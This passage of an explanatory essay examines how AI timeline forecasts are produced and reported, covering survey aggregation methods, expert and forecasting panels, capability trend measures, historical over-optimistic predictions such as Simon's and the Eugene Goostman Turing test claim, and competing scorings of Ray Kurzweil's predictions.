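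Half of the respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers then fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of time and probability.

The curve is a gamma distribution, which starts at zero, rises towards 100% and can have a long tail. Two numbers fix its shape. If respondent *i* gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ for the times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the researchers choose the curve *F*ᵢ that makes this sum as small as possible:

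(*p*₁ − *F*ᵢ(*t*₁))² + (*p*₂ − *F*ᵢ(*t*₂))² + (*p*₃ − *F*ᵢ(*t*₃))²

They then average the curves of all *N* respondents at each point in time:

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*_N(*t*)] / *N*

The headline year is the one in which this average reaches 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested which steps of the procedure matter. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points, so some of the fits are poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, however, the combined forecast hardly changed.

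The averaging method matters much more. A few enormous answers make the mean of the years people gave useless. In 2023 the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years. For full automation of labour, the mean was about 784,000 years.

Averaging probabilities limits the influence of such answers, since each must fall between 0% and 100%, but it also lets a group of doubters hold down the combined forecast. Suppose 40% of respondents think an event has almost no chance of happening for centuries. The combined forecast can reach 50% only when the other 60% give the event an average probability of about 83%, because 0.6 × 0.83 is roughly 0.5. It cannot reach 80% until some of the doubters also give the event a higher probability.

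Adamczewski found that respondents were roughly split on full automation, with one cluster putting its probability by 2100 near 0% and another near 100%. When he applied the original method, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. The 2843 date reflects the split between the clusters rather than anyone's considered forecast.

An alternative is to take the median probability for each year, so that how far the other answers lie from the middle has no effect. This produces a more confident forecast, with less weight on very early and very late dates. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly because it gives the same answer whether it is taken over probabilities or years, but he says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

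Respondents' answers also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, researchers were randomly assigned to one of two versions. Those asked to name years for fixed probabilities gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while the answers of those asked to name probabilities for fixed years put the same chance at 2057, 34 years away. The two versions are logically equivalent, and no one knows which gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally to get their well-known estimate of 2047.

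### Why occupations take so much longer than tasks

That effect is small compared with the effect of asking about occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts asks some respondents about every task and others about every occupation. In the first four surveys, the dates to which the two groups assigned a 50% chance were 75, 104, 69 and 56 years apart, respectively.

On the face of it, full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI. A surgeon's job is made of tasks, such as examining patients, operating and deciding when not to operate. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and nothing seems to be left of the job. An occupation may also require combining its tasks, but that is itself something a worker does, so "every task" ought to include it.

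The gap is already present in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not create it. These are the median responses from 2023:

| Question | Tasks | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but offer several possible explanations. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so someone who expects a world war might give a later date for occupations. This could explain some of the gap, but researchers would have to expect a lot of disruption to move the median from 20 years to 70.

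The evidence is mostly against physical work as the main cause of the gap between the task and occupation forecasts. The idea is that people may picture "tasks" as desk work and remember plumbing and surgery only when they read "occupations". But respondents in the occupations group first name a job they think will be among the last to be automated, and in 2023 the largest category of answers was computer and mathematical work. In the 2016 survey, the 50% date for automating AI research was 80 years away for respondents educated in Europe, 109 for those educated in Asia and 124 for those educated in North America. Yet the combined forecast had machines doing every task, which includes AI research, in 45 years.

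Those figures fit better with a third explanation, that thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious. Respondents in the occupations group estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated before they consider labour as a whole. By then they have a specific, difficult job in mind, often their own. The HLMI group answers an abstract question without considering particular jobs first. Respondents may also be imagining when employers would adopt the machines. Both questions tell them to consider only what is feasible, but that is easy to forget when picturing a hospital without surgeons.

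AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature at a time, for example by asking some people about all occupations without the warm-up questions. Until someone does this, there is no good reason to treat either date as researchers' actual view.

Adamczewski pools the answers to both questions with equal weight. Combined with his use of medians, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One objection is that pooling two incompatible answers produces a date that almost nobody gave. He replies that the original analysis already pools the fixed-year and fixed-probability versions, which are also incompatible, and that readers will remember a single number whatever researchers do. He seems to be right about readers. Among the first 20 works he found citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and none gave only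 the date for occupations.

More broadly, he advises against reporting a single year. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. That range describes expert opinion better than 2047, 2073 or 2116 does.

### Panels that reach a joint judgement

A survey records researchers' conclusions but very little of their reasoning. In a review panel, specialists can ask one another for reasons and can decline to name a date. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, has convened two panels that people often cite on this subject.

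Eric Horvitz, then the society's president, set up the earlier one in 2008 and invited its members. They discussed the long-term future of AI and were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve their own abilities and far surpass people. They gave no probability, so their view is hard to compare with others. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2016, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of HLMI. Someone who gives that estimate could reasonably call themselves a sceptic or say that the risk is far too large to ignore.

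A panel chosen by one person can easily reflect that person's circle, and it tends towards statements that all its members can accept. The AAAI's *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, led by Francesca Rossi, partly addressed this by adding a survey, which drew 475 responses. About 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

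The question behind that figure asked whether a method would lead to AGI, and it gave no date. Someone who expects a new idea to lead to AGI in 2032 and someone who expects AGI in 2150 would both answer "unlikely". The answers also depend on what respondents count as a current approach, because companies keep changing how they train their systems while still describing the work as scaling. The figure is good evidence that many researchers think something is missing, but it is of little use for estimating how long finding it will take.

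The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that experts disagree about whether automating AI research could greatly speed up progress in the coming decade. It cites a pilot study in which forecasters considered scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. In those scenarios, they estimated an 18% chance that AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. This question is much more useful than whether there will be an intelligence explosion, because it specifies how fast progress would be and what has to happen first.

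### Forecasting panels

Forecasting panels put such questions to the same people repeatedly and score the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the largest, which it describes in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month it surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists and compares their forecasts with the public's. Some questions will have clear answers within a few years. For example, experts on the panel expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%, according to Portfolio.

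AGI is harder because somebody has to decide when it has arrived. The institute's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This leaves out roofing and nursing, which HLMI includes, but sets a higher standard for office work than Müller and Bostrom's "typical human".

In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

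Assuming that AGI arrives this century makes the estimated date earlier. An expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 overall (0.8 × 0.5). Her overall estimate reaches 50% later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. This is only a rough guide to the panel's views, since the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. But it would be wrong to conclude from the institute's figures that experts expect AGI by 2050.

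Letting the panel decide whether something has happened is a sensible way to settle questions that can't be answered with a statistic, but it can confuse people about what a forecast means. In one question, the institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would later choose each as the closest match. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and readers objected, including the blogger titotal.

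The objection was correct. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate, but think 23% of her colleagues will mistake it for rapid progress. Another might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will recognise it, and otherwise expect nobody to choose that scenario. Both would answer 23%, although the first gives rapid progress no chance. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected both its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*, according to comments on the post. The AGI question does not have quite the same flaw, because most of the panel will either agree or not. The forecasts still depend on how future panel members will interpret the definition.

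### Measured trends

Measurements avoid the problem of wording, though forecasts based on them may not. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. It fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A one-hour horizon means the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however quickly the system itself works.

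The horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set contains too few tasks that long. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, though several more recent estimates of the doubling time are about four months.

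A forecaster can turn this into a date with the same arithmetic Kurzweil used for hardware. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which is just over a year at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. Going to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is a little over two years at the faster rate and about four at the slower one. But the calculation needs a target, and nobody can tell from METR's data, or otherwise, which task length would amount to AGI. There is also no agreed success rate, and few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. A forecaster must also assume that success on well-defined software problems carries over to work with vague goals and uncooperative colleagues.

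The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, is a broader measure. It combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, so researchers can compare systems that never took the same tests. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The best score has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year. If that continues, it will be around 225 in September 2030. But no score on the index represents human performance across all the work people do, so a forecaster can calculate the score for 2030 without knowing what a system with that score could do.

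Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI models on work closer to ordinary jobs. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers. In the second quarter of 2024, the models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take a person roughly an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded at more than 70%.

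The study also tested two accounts of how automation happens. In the first, AI abruptly becomes able to do a narrow group of tasks, then moves on to the next group. In the second, its performance improves gradually on nearly all tasks. The workers' evaluations mostly support the second account. This makes it harder to name a single year when machines will match people, because the answer depends on the success rate required.

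Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to complete most text-based tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030 if recent trends persist. The forecast depends on that condition, as did the one for the price of computing. They also count work as successful if its quality is "minimally sufficient", which is well short of what HLMI requires.

A high success rate on single tasks may also not be enough to automate a job. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks and a model's failures are independent. If the model succeeds at each task 88% of the time, it would complete all ten only 28% of the time. With a 97% success rate on each task, it would complete all ten 74% of the time.

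## What happens to a claim between the laboratory and the news

Most people learn about machine intelligence from the news, not from the surveys and measurements that researchers publish. A researcher describes a result, an employer or funder publicises it, a reporter writes it up, an editor adds a headline, and other outlets copy the story, sometimes years later. Exaggeration can enter at any step. In several of the best-known cases, much of it came from the researchers or their institutions.

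### Four predictions for 1967

In 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk to a meeting of operations researchers, who use mathematics to help organisations make decisions. He had written it with Allen Newell, and the two were among the founders of AI research. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), a post on an economics blog, reprints long extracts. Simon predicted that within ten years:

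- a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs.

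The journal *Operations Research* printed the talk early in 1958 under both men's names, so no reporter can have garbled it. Simon also made a larger prediction, without a date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

Simon had some evidence for his predictions. He and Newell had written a program with J. C. Shaw that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and other researchers had programs that played a fair game of checkers or designed small electric motors. Simon told his audience that his assertions were very strong and that there were still very few successful programs of this kind, but he gave a ten-year deadline anyway.

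The chess prediction is the easiest to score. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until 1997, so it took 40 years instead of ten. The Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, is a reasonable candidate for the theorem. A program at Argonne National Laboratory proved it in 1996, though people had chosen the problem, and mathematicians could argue about whether it was important enough.

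When the prediction about music came true depends on the critics. Simon said in the same talk that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music which a competent judge found "aesthetically interesting", so a generous scorer might have accepted the prediction almost at once, while a strict one could have waited decades. The prediction about psychology failed. Programs became an important way of expressing theories about memory and problem solving, but most psychologists did not start writing their theories as programs or descriptions of programs.

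Simon, however, regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He was replying to William Rapaport, a computer scientist who had e-mailed him to ask for a reference for a paper on the Turing test (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). Simon did not explain how he had scored the predictions. Kurzweil has also judged his own forecasts generously.

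Some of Simon's peers objected immediately. In a book chapter on Simon, Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a letter that the mathematician Richard Bellman published in the same journal in 1958. Bellman thought it "irresponsible" to claim that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words for machines. Simon and Newell stood by their wording. Readers of the journal could follow this argument, but anyone who later saw only a list of the four predictions would not know about it.

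### The machine that taught itself

Frank Rosenblatt made both a bold claim and a careful one about his perceptron in the same article. He was a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and the US Navy's research office began funding his project in July 1957. In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, Rosenblatt (1958) announced that there would soon be a machine that could perceive, recognise and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

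A perceptron is an early kind of neural network. Light-sensitive points connect at random to a layer of association units, which feed a response unit that outputs 1 or 0. One set of association units pushes the output towards 1 and another towards 0, and the set with the stronger total signal determines the output. An association unit's signal grows stronger whenever the unit is active, and it grows faster for units in the set that determined the output.

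An experimenter teaches the machine to tell squares from circles by showing it many squares while forcing the answer 1, and many circles while forcing the answer 0. A new square tends to activate many of the same units as earlier squares, so the machine will probably answer 1 without help. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units on each side, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% of the time on new ones.

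In this experiment a person supplies the right answers. Rosenblatt reported that without them, this type of perceptron ended up giving the same answer to everything. He then found a proof that a modified version, in which the units' strength gradually decays, would sort its inputs into meaningful classes without training. His bold opening depended on the modified version, but the simulations he had completed, on an IBM 704 computer, were of the original type. Simulations of the modified version were still running, and he expected to have a physical machine within a year.

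Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison Was a Woman* quotes a New York Times headline from 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The headline fairly summarizes what Rosenblatt was claiming that summer. It presents a theorem and an unfinished test as something a machine already does, but Rosenblatt's own opening had come close to doing the same.

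Other newspapers went much further. In the preface to *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), Rosenblatt complained that the popular press had handled the 1958 announcement with the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". His example was a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", which resembles nothing in his article.

Rosenblatt blamed the press for only part of the hostility to his work. He conceded that his early reports had lacked mathematical rigour, and he thought other scientists had misunderstood his purpose. He wrote that a perceptron was first of all a model of the brain, not an invention for recognising patterns. Readers of the 1958 article would have found this hard to guess, because in it he suggested that perceptrons might one day read handwriting, obey spoken commands, translate speech, summarise scientific papers, fly aircraft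 and explore space.

Neural networks can now do most of the things on that list. Rosenblatt was also careful about timing. He wrote that such speculation could not really be evaluated yet, that nobody should expect practical applications in the immediate future, and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years". These qualifications come at the end of a long technical article, where a hurried reporter was least likely to find them.

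### "Three to eight years"

The most quoted failed prediction in AI comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Brad Darrach's 1970 *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had recently told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, and a few months later it would be a genius.

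If Minsky said this, he was predicting a machine with human intelligence by 1978 at the latest. Darrach is the only source for the quotation, and there are reasons to be cautious about him. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and treated the robot as a person throughout. When it paused in front of a platform too high for its wheels, Darrach wrote that it was thinking the same thing he was. This made a good story, and a quotation promising more of the same would have been very tempting.

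On the other hand, Minsky did like to say startling things. The science journalist John Horgan describes a 1993 visit to him in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* (2026). Before the visit, a former associate of Minsky's begged Horgan not to exploit Minsky's taste for outrageous remarks. The associate advised him to ask Minsky whether he meant what he had said, and to leave it out unless Minsky said it three times. By that rule, a single remark to Darrach would not count as a forecast, even if Darrach recorded it accurately.

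Darrach's own article contains good evidence against the timetable, which had a machine reading Shakespeare by 1978. The robot understood about 100 words of written English. Darrach reported that computers were "still in nursery school" with ordinary language, and that no program could learn by browsing through a book. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. According to Papert, it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she did not have it for lunch.

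Darrach also asked other AI researchers about the prediction, and many thought it somewhat wishful. He wrote that "Give us 15 years" was a common reply, and that everyone agreed such a machine would come. Elsewhere in the article, he mentioned computer scientists who considered talk of independent machines "cybernetic hoopla", but said most of them were engineers preoccupied with hardware.

Minsky's colleagues predicted fifteen years, which was still far too soon, so using their figure instead of his would not have made the article's forecast correct. Darrach had visited laboratories where optimists worked, so the people he asked were probably not typical of the field. In Michie's poll, published three years later, the most common answer was more than 50 years.

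### A pass mark of 30%

The University of Reading's announcement of June 2014 is a much clearer case, because the organisers later published the conversations. Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah had run a Turing test competition at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June, and one entry, Eugene Goostman, was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. In *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the university declared that a machine had passed the test for the first time, because Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, above the 30% pass mark.

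Each of the 30 judges held a five-minute typed conversation with Eugene and, on the other half of the screen, with a hidden person. The organisers had told the judges that one of the two was a machine. Afterwards each judge marked each partner as human, machine or unsure. In *Can machines think?* (2015), Warwick and Shah print the ten pairs of conversations in which the judge failed to identify Eugene as the machine, give the verdict in each case and describe other judges' mistakes. Readers can reconstruct all 30 results from their notes.

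| Judge's verdict on Eugene | Person marked human | Person marked unsure | Person marked machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Machine | 17 | 1 | 2 | 20 |

Eugene convinced six of the 30 judges, or 20%, that it was human. The university's statement that 33% were convinced is false on the organisers' own evidence, because it counts four judges who were unsure. Only two judges took Eugene for the human and the person for the machine.

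Warwick and Shah have an argument for counting the unsure judges. In 1950 Turing wrote that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making "the right identification" after five minutes of questioning. A judge who is unsure has not made the right identification, so on this reading Eugene scored 33%. This count is defensible, but it measures how often judges failed to recognise a machine, and the university described it as how often the machine convinced them that it was human.

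There is also a dispute about whether 30% was ever a pass mark. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing there, told several news outlets it was not. Turing was predicting how well machines would do by about 2000. For the test itself he proposed a stricter standard, under which the interrogator has to be wrong as often as when the game is played between a man and a woman. Like the organisers, several accounts treat Turing's forecast as the scoring rule, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and how to score the game is still a matter of considerable debate. If Shanahan is right, the 2014 result at most fulfilled one of Turing's predictions, about 14 years late.

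Imperial also objected that the test was too easy, because a judge will forgive a foreign teenager's odd grammar and gaps in knowledge. Warwick and Shah answer that Eugene did not reveal his persona in most of the ten conversations, and that he did well mainly by asking questions and changing the subject. The claim to be first was also weak, because in 1972 a chatbot called PARRY convinced 48% of psychiatrists that it was a person with schizophrenia.

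Even the change from failing to passing was small. Eugene had scored 25% in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a post on the event's blog, Turing Tests in 2014. The organisers required a score above 30%, so Eugene had to fool at least ten of the 30 judges, and it fooled exactly ten. A sample this small is also compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 51%.

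Very little of the exaggeration came from reporters. The first version of the university's page called Eugene a "supercomputer", although the next sentence described it as a computer programme. The university later corrected the page and noted the correction, but the copy on Phys.org, *First Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), still had the mistake in April 2024.

News outlets varied in how firmly they stated the result. Computer Weekly's *Turing Test 2014 marks historic milestone in artificial intelligence* (2014) repeated that a program had "made history". The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) gave the pass as fact in its headline, which also asked whether the program really thinks, but its summary said only that Eugene had "possibly" met Turing's definition. Three days after the event, Physics Today's *Competition claims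 a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) presented the result as a claim and reported criticisms from the technology site Techdirt. A Communications of the ACM writer describing the announcement noted that there was "no big party" at the Royal Society.

Readers could find sceptical reporting within days, but the sceptics mostly accepted the reported number and argued about what the result meant. Imperial, on its page disputing the pass, also reported that Eugene had convinced ten of the 30 judges that it was a real person. Until the organisers published their paper the following year, nobody outside the event could easily have known that four of the ten were merely unsure.

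### Old dates in new stories

Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI (2029) and the singularity (2045) are much older than many of the stories about them. Outlets in several countries reported the dates again in 2026, and one chain of copied stories can be traced back to its start.

The Hungarian news site Origo reported that Kurzweil expects machines with human-level intelligence within five years and the complete fusion of people and machines by 2045. Origo named no article as its source, but its story matches, almost point by point, one that Darren Orf wrote for the American magazine Popular Mechanics. Both include the same remark by the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy about a "hybrid future", and both end with the flying cars in *Back to the Future Part II*. A Croatian newspaper, Glas Slavonije, reprinted Orf's article as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (2026), or "People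 will reach the singularity within 19 years". Orf relied on Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, a TED talk and an interview in the Guardian.

The "five years" come from the TED talk, in which Kurzweil said he was sticking to his five-year prediction. Counted from 2024, the year of the book, that meant 2029. Orf kept the phrase, and Origo turned it into a statement about the present. A reader in 2026 would therefore take the forecast to be 2031, although Kurzweil had not changed his date.

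Origo also dropped a qualification. Kurzweil told the Guardian that from the early 2030s, medicine might give people back each year they lose to ageing, but that this was not a solid guarantee of living forever, because there would still be accidents. Orf included the warning, while Origo said only that ageing would become stoppable. Orf ended by writing that there was currently no evidence against Kurzweil's forecast, which was already generous to Kurzweil. Origo went further and concluded that nothing seemed to stand in the way of this huge change.

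Both articles contain the same error. Orf wrote that in 1999 Kurzweil tied human-level AI to a machine performing a trillion (10¹²) operations per second, which he expected in 2029. Kurzweil's 1999 book estimates the brain's capacity at 20,000 times that rate. At the yearly doubling he assumed there, $2,000 worth of specialised chips would have reached a trillion operations per second in about 2006. The articles merged a hardware threshold with a separate date for intelligence, but neither gives the figures a reader would need to notice this.

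Counting down to a forecast's date makes an old forecast look new. In 2026 the headline was "within 19 years," and an editor can print "within 18 years" in 2027 without any new work by Kurzweil or anyone else. A reader who sees the prediction every year may mistake one man's estimate for a growing body of evidence. Reporting a forecast more than once is fine, and Kurzweil deserves credit for keeping to dates people can hold him to.

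Other outlets added their own mistakes. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea began with a talk Kurzweil gave in Boston in February 2008 and wrote that his 2029 prediction seemed to be coming true "with mathematical precision". It said that under his law of accelerating returns, technological power doubles every two decades, and added that this had proved rather conservative. Kurzweil actually claimed that it doubles every year, which over 20 years means growth by a factor of about a million instead of two.

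In March 2026 the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported Kurzweil's claim that 86% of his predictions come true. The agency correctly attributed the figure to him but did not tell readers that he had graded the predictions himself. Armstrong's volunteers had rated fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as even weakly true.

### Who the news quotes

Individual cases can't show what coverage is usually like, since people remember the worst ones. In content analysis, a more systematic method, researchers collect a large set of articles and classify each by the same rules. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the University of Oxford used this method in the Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) to study eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. They recorded what prompted each article and where its sources worked, and also read the coverage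 for recurring themes.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* reports that nearly 60% of the articles in its sample were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry, ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots and brain preservation. People from industry made up 33% of the sources, and academics about 17%. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, the institute's later study of which academics reporters quote, repeats the 17% figure.

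Brennen's team concluded that news outlets often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI. According to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, they also thought British coverage encouraged people to expect what they called a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies able to solve almost any problem. This exaggeration is subtler than a wrong date, because each article might describe one product accurately while hundreds of them together suggest that AI can do almost anything.

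The percentages are weaker evidence of hype than they seem. They measure who prompted a story and who was quoted in it, and an article about a new phone can quote the manufacturer without exaggerating. The same figures for cars or medicines would help show whether AI gets unusually soft coverage. Industry and university sources are also hard to separate in AI, because many leading researchers work or have worked for companies.

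Using more academic sources might not have made the coverage more cautious. Simon, Rosenblatt, Minsky and Warwick all worked at universities or university laboratories, and a reporter who asked an independent professor in 1970 might well have heard "give us 15 years". Brennen's figures also describe British news in 2018, years before chatbots became everyday products and AI companies became some of the world's most closely watched businesses.

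## Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions, scored

Kurzweil has published so many dated predictions that his record can be checked more thoroughly than almost any other futurist's, but estimates of how often he is right range from 7% to 86%. Assessors mostly agree about what the world was like in 2009 and 2019 but disagree about what he predicted, how to count his predictions and how much lateness to allow.

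### Kurzweil's own count

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed the 147 predictions he counted for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 (78%) entirely correct, 12 (8%) essentially correct, 17 (12%) partly correct and 3 (2%) wrong. News outlets still repeat the combined figure for the first two groups, 86%.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a few years. He thought this was fair because the book made predictions for decades, not for particular years.

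In January 2010, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He told a blogger then that 89 were entirely correct, 13 essentially correct, 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off and 1 just wrong. IEEE Spectrum noted that the wrong one was supposedly a joke. By October he counted 147 predictions in the same pages, and Armstrong later divided them into 172. None of these counts is dishonest, since prose can be divided into predictions in different ways, but the percentage correct depends heavily on how it is divided.

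Kurzweil also complained that critics chose their examples unfairly. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, and ignored almost all the others. The complaint is reasonable, and the best answer is for people other than Kurzweil to grade the whole list.

### What the volunteers found

Armstrong had two groups of volunteers rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Among the nine people he recruited himself, 42% of ratings were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Among volunteers from a site called Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. Armstrong had first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five of them true to some extent.

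*Assessing Kurzweil* concluded that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%. It considered even 30% much better than chance, because most of the statements were specific enough to be wrong in many ways. It judged Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

One possible defence of Kurzweil is that the volunteers did not know about the latest products. A reader suggested a good test, which was to show them Kurzweil's arguments and see how many marks they changed. Without it, it is hard to say how much of the gap between 42% and 86% comes from the volunteers' ignorance and how much from Kurzweil marking himself generously.

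In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers sent back 3,078 ratings.

| Rating | Share of ratings for 2019 |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, and they marked all five false.

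Armstrong asked the assessors to judge the world as it had been in 2019. This mattered because, by the time they replied, the pandemic had moved many classes and meetings online, making two of Kurzweil's failed predictions look true. The technology had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person. Kurzweil's method is for estimating when machines will be able to do something, and it is little help in predicting how people will choose to use them.

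### How to get 7%

The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded several well-known futurists in 2022. For Kurzweil he used a list of predictions on Wikipedia, because one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited that list to support the 86% figure. Luu found 59 predictions clear enough to grade and marked 4 correct (7%). Including some borderline cases raises the score to 7 out of 62 (11%).

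Luu graded each prediction as written, so one false part made the whole prediction false. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a process resembling natural selection) would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because only neural networks were widely used by then. A reader who wanted to know whether Kurzweil foresaw the direction of AI would surely give him a lot of credit for this prediction.

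The choice of list also mattered. Wikipedia's version left out one of Kurzweil's successes, a 1990 forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion by about the end of the decade. But it also left out some bad misses, such as a prediction that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019.

Luu also criticised how people read Armstrong's results for 2019. The 12% is a share of ratings, so it doesn't show that 12% of the predictions were true. If half the raters mark a statement true and half mark it false, it adds equally to both totals, even though the raters as a group have reached no verdict. Luu therefore averaged the ratings for each statement, from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and rounded to the nearest grade. Only 3 of the 105 statements came out as true, and 32 came out as false.

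*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, tried other ways of combining the same ratings.

| A statement counts as true if | True statements, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| its average rating is below 1.5 | 3 |
| its median rating is 1 | 6 |
| its average rating is below 2 | 8 |
| "true" is its most common rating | 14 |

The share of predictions counted as true can therefore range from 3% to 13% with the same ratings. An average below 1.5 is a very demanding standard, since a few raters who misread a statement or get a fact wrong can push its average above that. For a statement about cochlear implants, which let some deaf people hear, the most common rating was "true", but enough raters chose 4 or 5 to raise the average to about 2.5. Raters may have disagreed about what counts as "widely used".

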